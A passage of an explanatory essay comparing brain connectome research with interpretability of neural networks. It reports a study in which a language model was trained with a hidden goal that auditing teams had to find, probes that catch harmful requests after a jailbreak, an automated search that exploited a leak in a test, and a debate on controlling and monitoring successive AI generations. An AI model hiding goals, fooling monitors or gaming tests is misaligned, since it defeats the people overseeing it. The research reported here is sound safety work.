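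The connectome cases are mostly relevant to explaining a system, and the fly's compass suggests that people do this faster when they already have an idea of what they might find. But Nanda describes a case in which interpretability found something people didn't already know. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and others found chess problems that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not. They extracted the concept AlphaZero was using and taught it to the grandmasters, who said they had learned something. Nanda knows of no other case like it, and says it was "a big pain".

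A partial explanation can also be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, finished first. Nanda's team tested probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that detect one property from a model's activations. When users tricked a model into helping with a harmful request, a probe could still detect from the model's activations that the request was harmful, using little enough compute to check every conversation. Neither result required understanding the whole model or could have been obtained in the same way from its outputs. Nanda cautions that nobody has yet tried very hard to fool the probes.

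### Explaining how a network learned

In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why a perfect map of the brain would help, when people have all the weights of language models and still can't say why the models are intelligent. Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organizations, answered that people can describe a language model without explaining its trained weights. They know its architecture, learning rule, starting values and training data, and the score that training improves. He described the circuit for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, as only "some incredibly complicated learned pattern".

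He cites an argument by Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (Kording also studied the microprocessor) that a network trained to predict a system as complicated as the stock market will have internal computations too complicated for interpretability ever to capture fully. But the procedure that produced the network may be short. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and training then sets its millions of weights.

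Marblestone has held a version of this view for a decade. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) contrast neuroscience's focus on detailed circuits with machine learning, which usually starts from a simple architecture and optimizes a cost function, the score that training is meant to lower. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone argues that researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected training signals, and that evolution probably built many specialized training signals into the brain. The fly, for example, has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each sends its signal to a different part of the mushroom body.

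Patel's objection was a good one, because people know the recipe for a language model from having written it, not from reading the weights, which are the real counterpart of a connectome. Marblestone replied that he would use a connectome as a huge set of constraints for choosing among learning rules and architectures. Basic facts, such as how many types of dopamine signal there are, would take an extremely long time to collect through separate experiments.

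Flyvis, which combines the fly's wiring with a guess about what the circuit is for, is probably the best evidence for his approach. It also shows the approach's limit, since the same recipe produced networks that work in different ways. If the question is whether a particular model has a hidden goal, the answer is in its weights and may not be in the recipe.

The worm fits his picture less well, because its wiring is much the same in every animal and so comes mostly from its genes. Marblestone allows for this in his essay by adopting Byrnes's theory that one part of the brain learns and another, mostly hardwired part supplies the training signals. A map should be most informative about the hardwired part. An artificial network that starts from random weights has no such part, since the people who train it supply the signals from outside.

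A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed using the recipe to explain a single answer. If a model said "apple", the explanation would identify the training examples that pushed it toward "apple" and where they came from. This could satisfy someone who wants to know who or what is responsible. It would not show how the model will respond to a different prompt, and someone with only the weights file can't try it.

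### Scale, speed and help from AI

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand, as the modular-addition network and ARC's much smaller one showed. Biologists are still working on the worm's 302 neurons after four decades, but that doesn't by itself mean that language models, with billions of weights, can't be understood. A network's regularity matters more than its size, and nobody knows how regular large language models are. The reduction in work that Olah counts on in image networks is much smaller in language models.

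Weights are also far cheaper to get than a connectome, since copying a weights file costs almost nothing. Marblestone cites an estimate of several billion dollars for a first mouse connectome. E11 Bio, one of the organizations his nonprofit supports, hopes to bring that down to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times bigger than a mouse's.

Experiments on artificial networks are faster by a similarly large margin. At their pace, Randi and colleagues could have made at most about 9,000 stimulations across all their worms. A computer can run that many tests on a small artificial network in seconds and get the same result each time. This advantage should help a lot where we lack understanding because we lack data, as with the worm's crawling. It has helped less with ARC, where the problem is not a lack of data.

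Some of the speed depends on the weights staying fixed. Byrnes expects future AI systems to keep learning as they work, as brains do, and argues that reading the morning newspaper would then be enough to call every earlier experiment on such a system into question. Belrose replied that researchers could include the learning in their experiments, and Sotala added that reading a newspaper changes very little about how a person behaves. Belrose and Sotala are probably right about small changes, but Byrnes has in mind systems that learn new trades over years. Even modest learning can matter in the worm, since the salt level a worm grew up in can reverse how its AIB neuron responds.

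AI assistance might matter more than any of this. It already helps biologists trace neurons, although people still have to correct the results. It is better suited to artificial networks, because a program can check a proposed explanation automatically. The program can replace neurons with formulas, as Nanda and colleagues did, and measure how much worse the network performs, without an animal experiment.

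But the reliability of such a check depends on its design. Dhawan's automated search through flyvis mostly found sets of connections that exploited a leak in the test, and Méloux and colleagues found that several explanations of one network could pass the usual standards. An AI system that proposes thousands of explanations an hour would run into both problems far more often, so people would need stricter tests before they could trust its explanations.

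Belrose and Pope expect AI assistance to solve the problem of control, because each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thinks this works if each generation can make sure the next shares its aims. He doesn't think it clearly works if people can only monitor the new systems well enough to prevent disaster while using their labor. Marks wants a concrete proposal before he accepts odds as low as 1%. Soares's worry about the order of discoveries also applies here, because an AI that can work out why a network is inefficient can also help build a better one, whose weights people would then have to explain.
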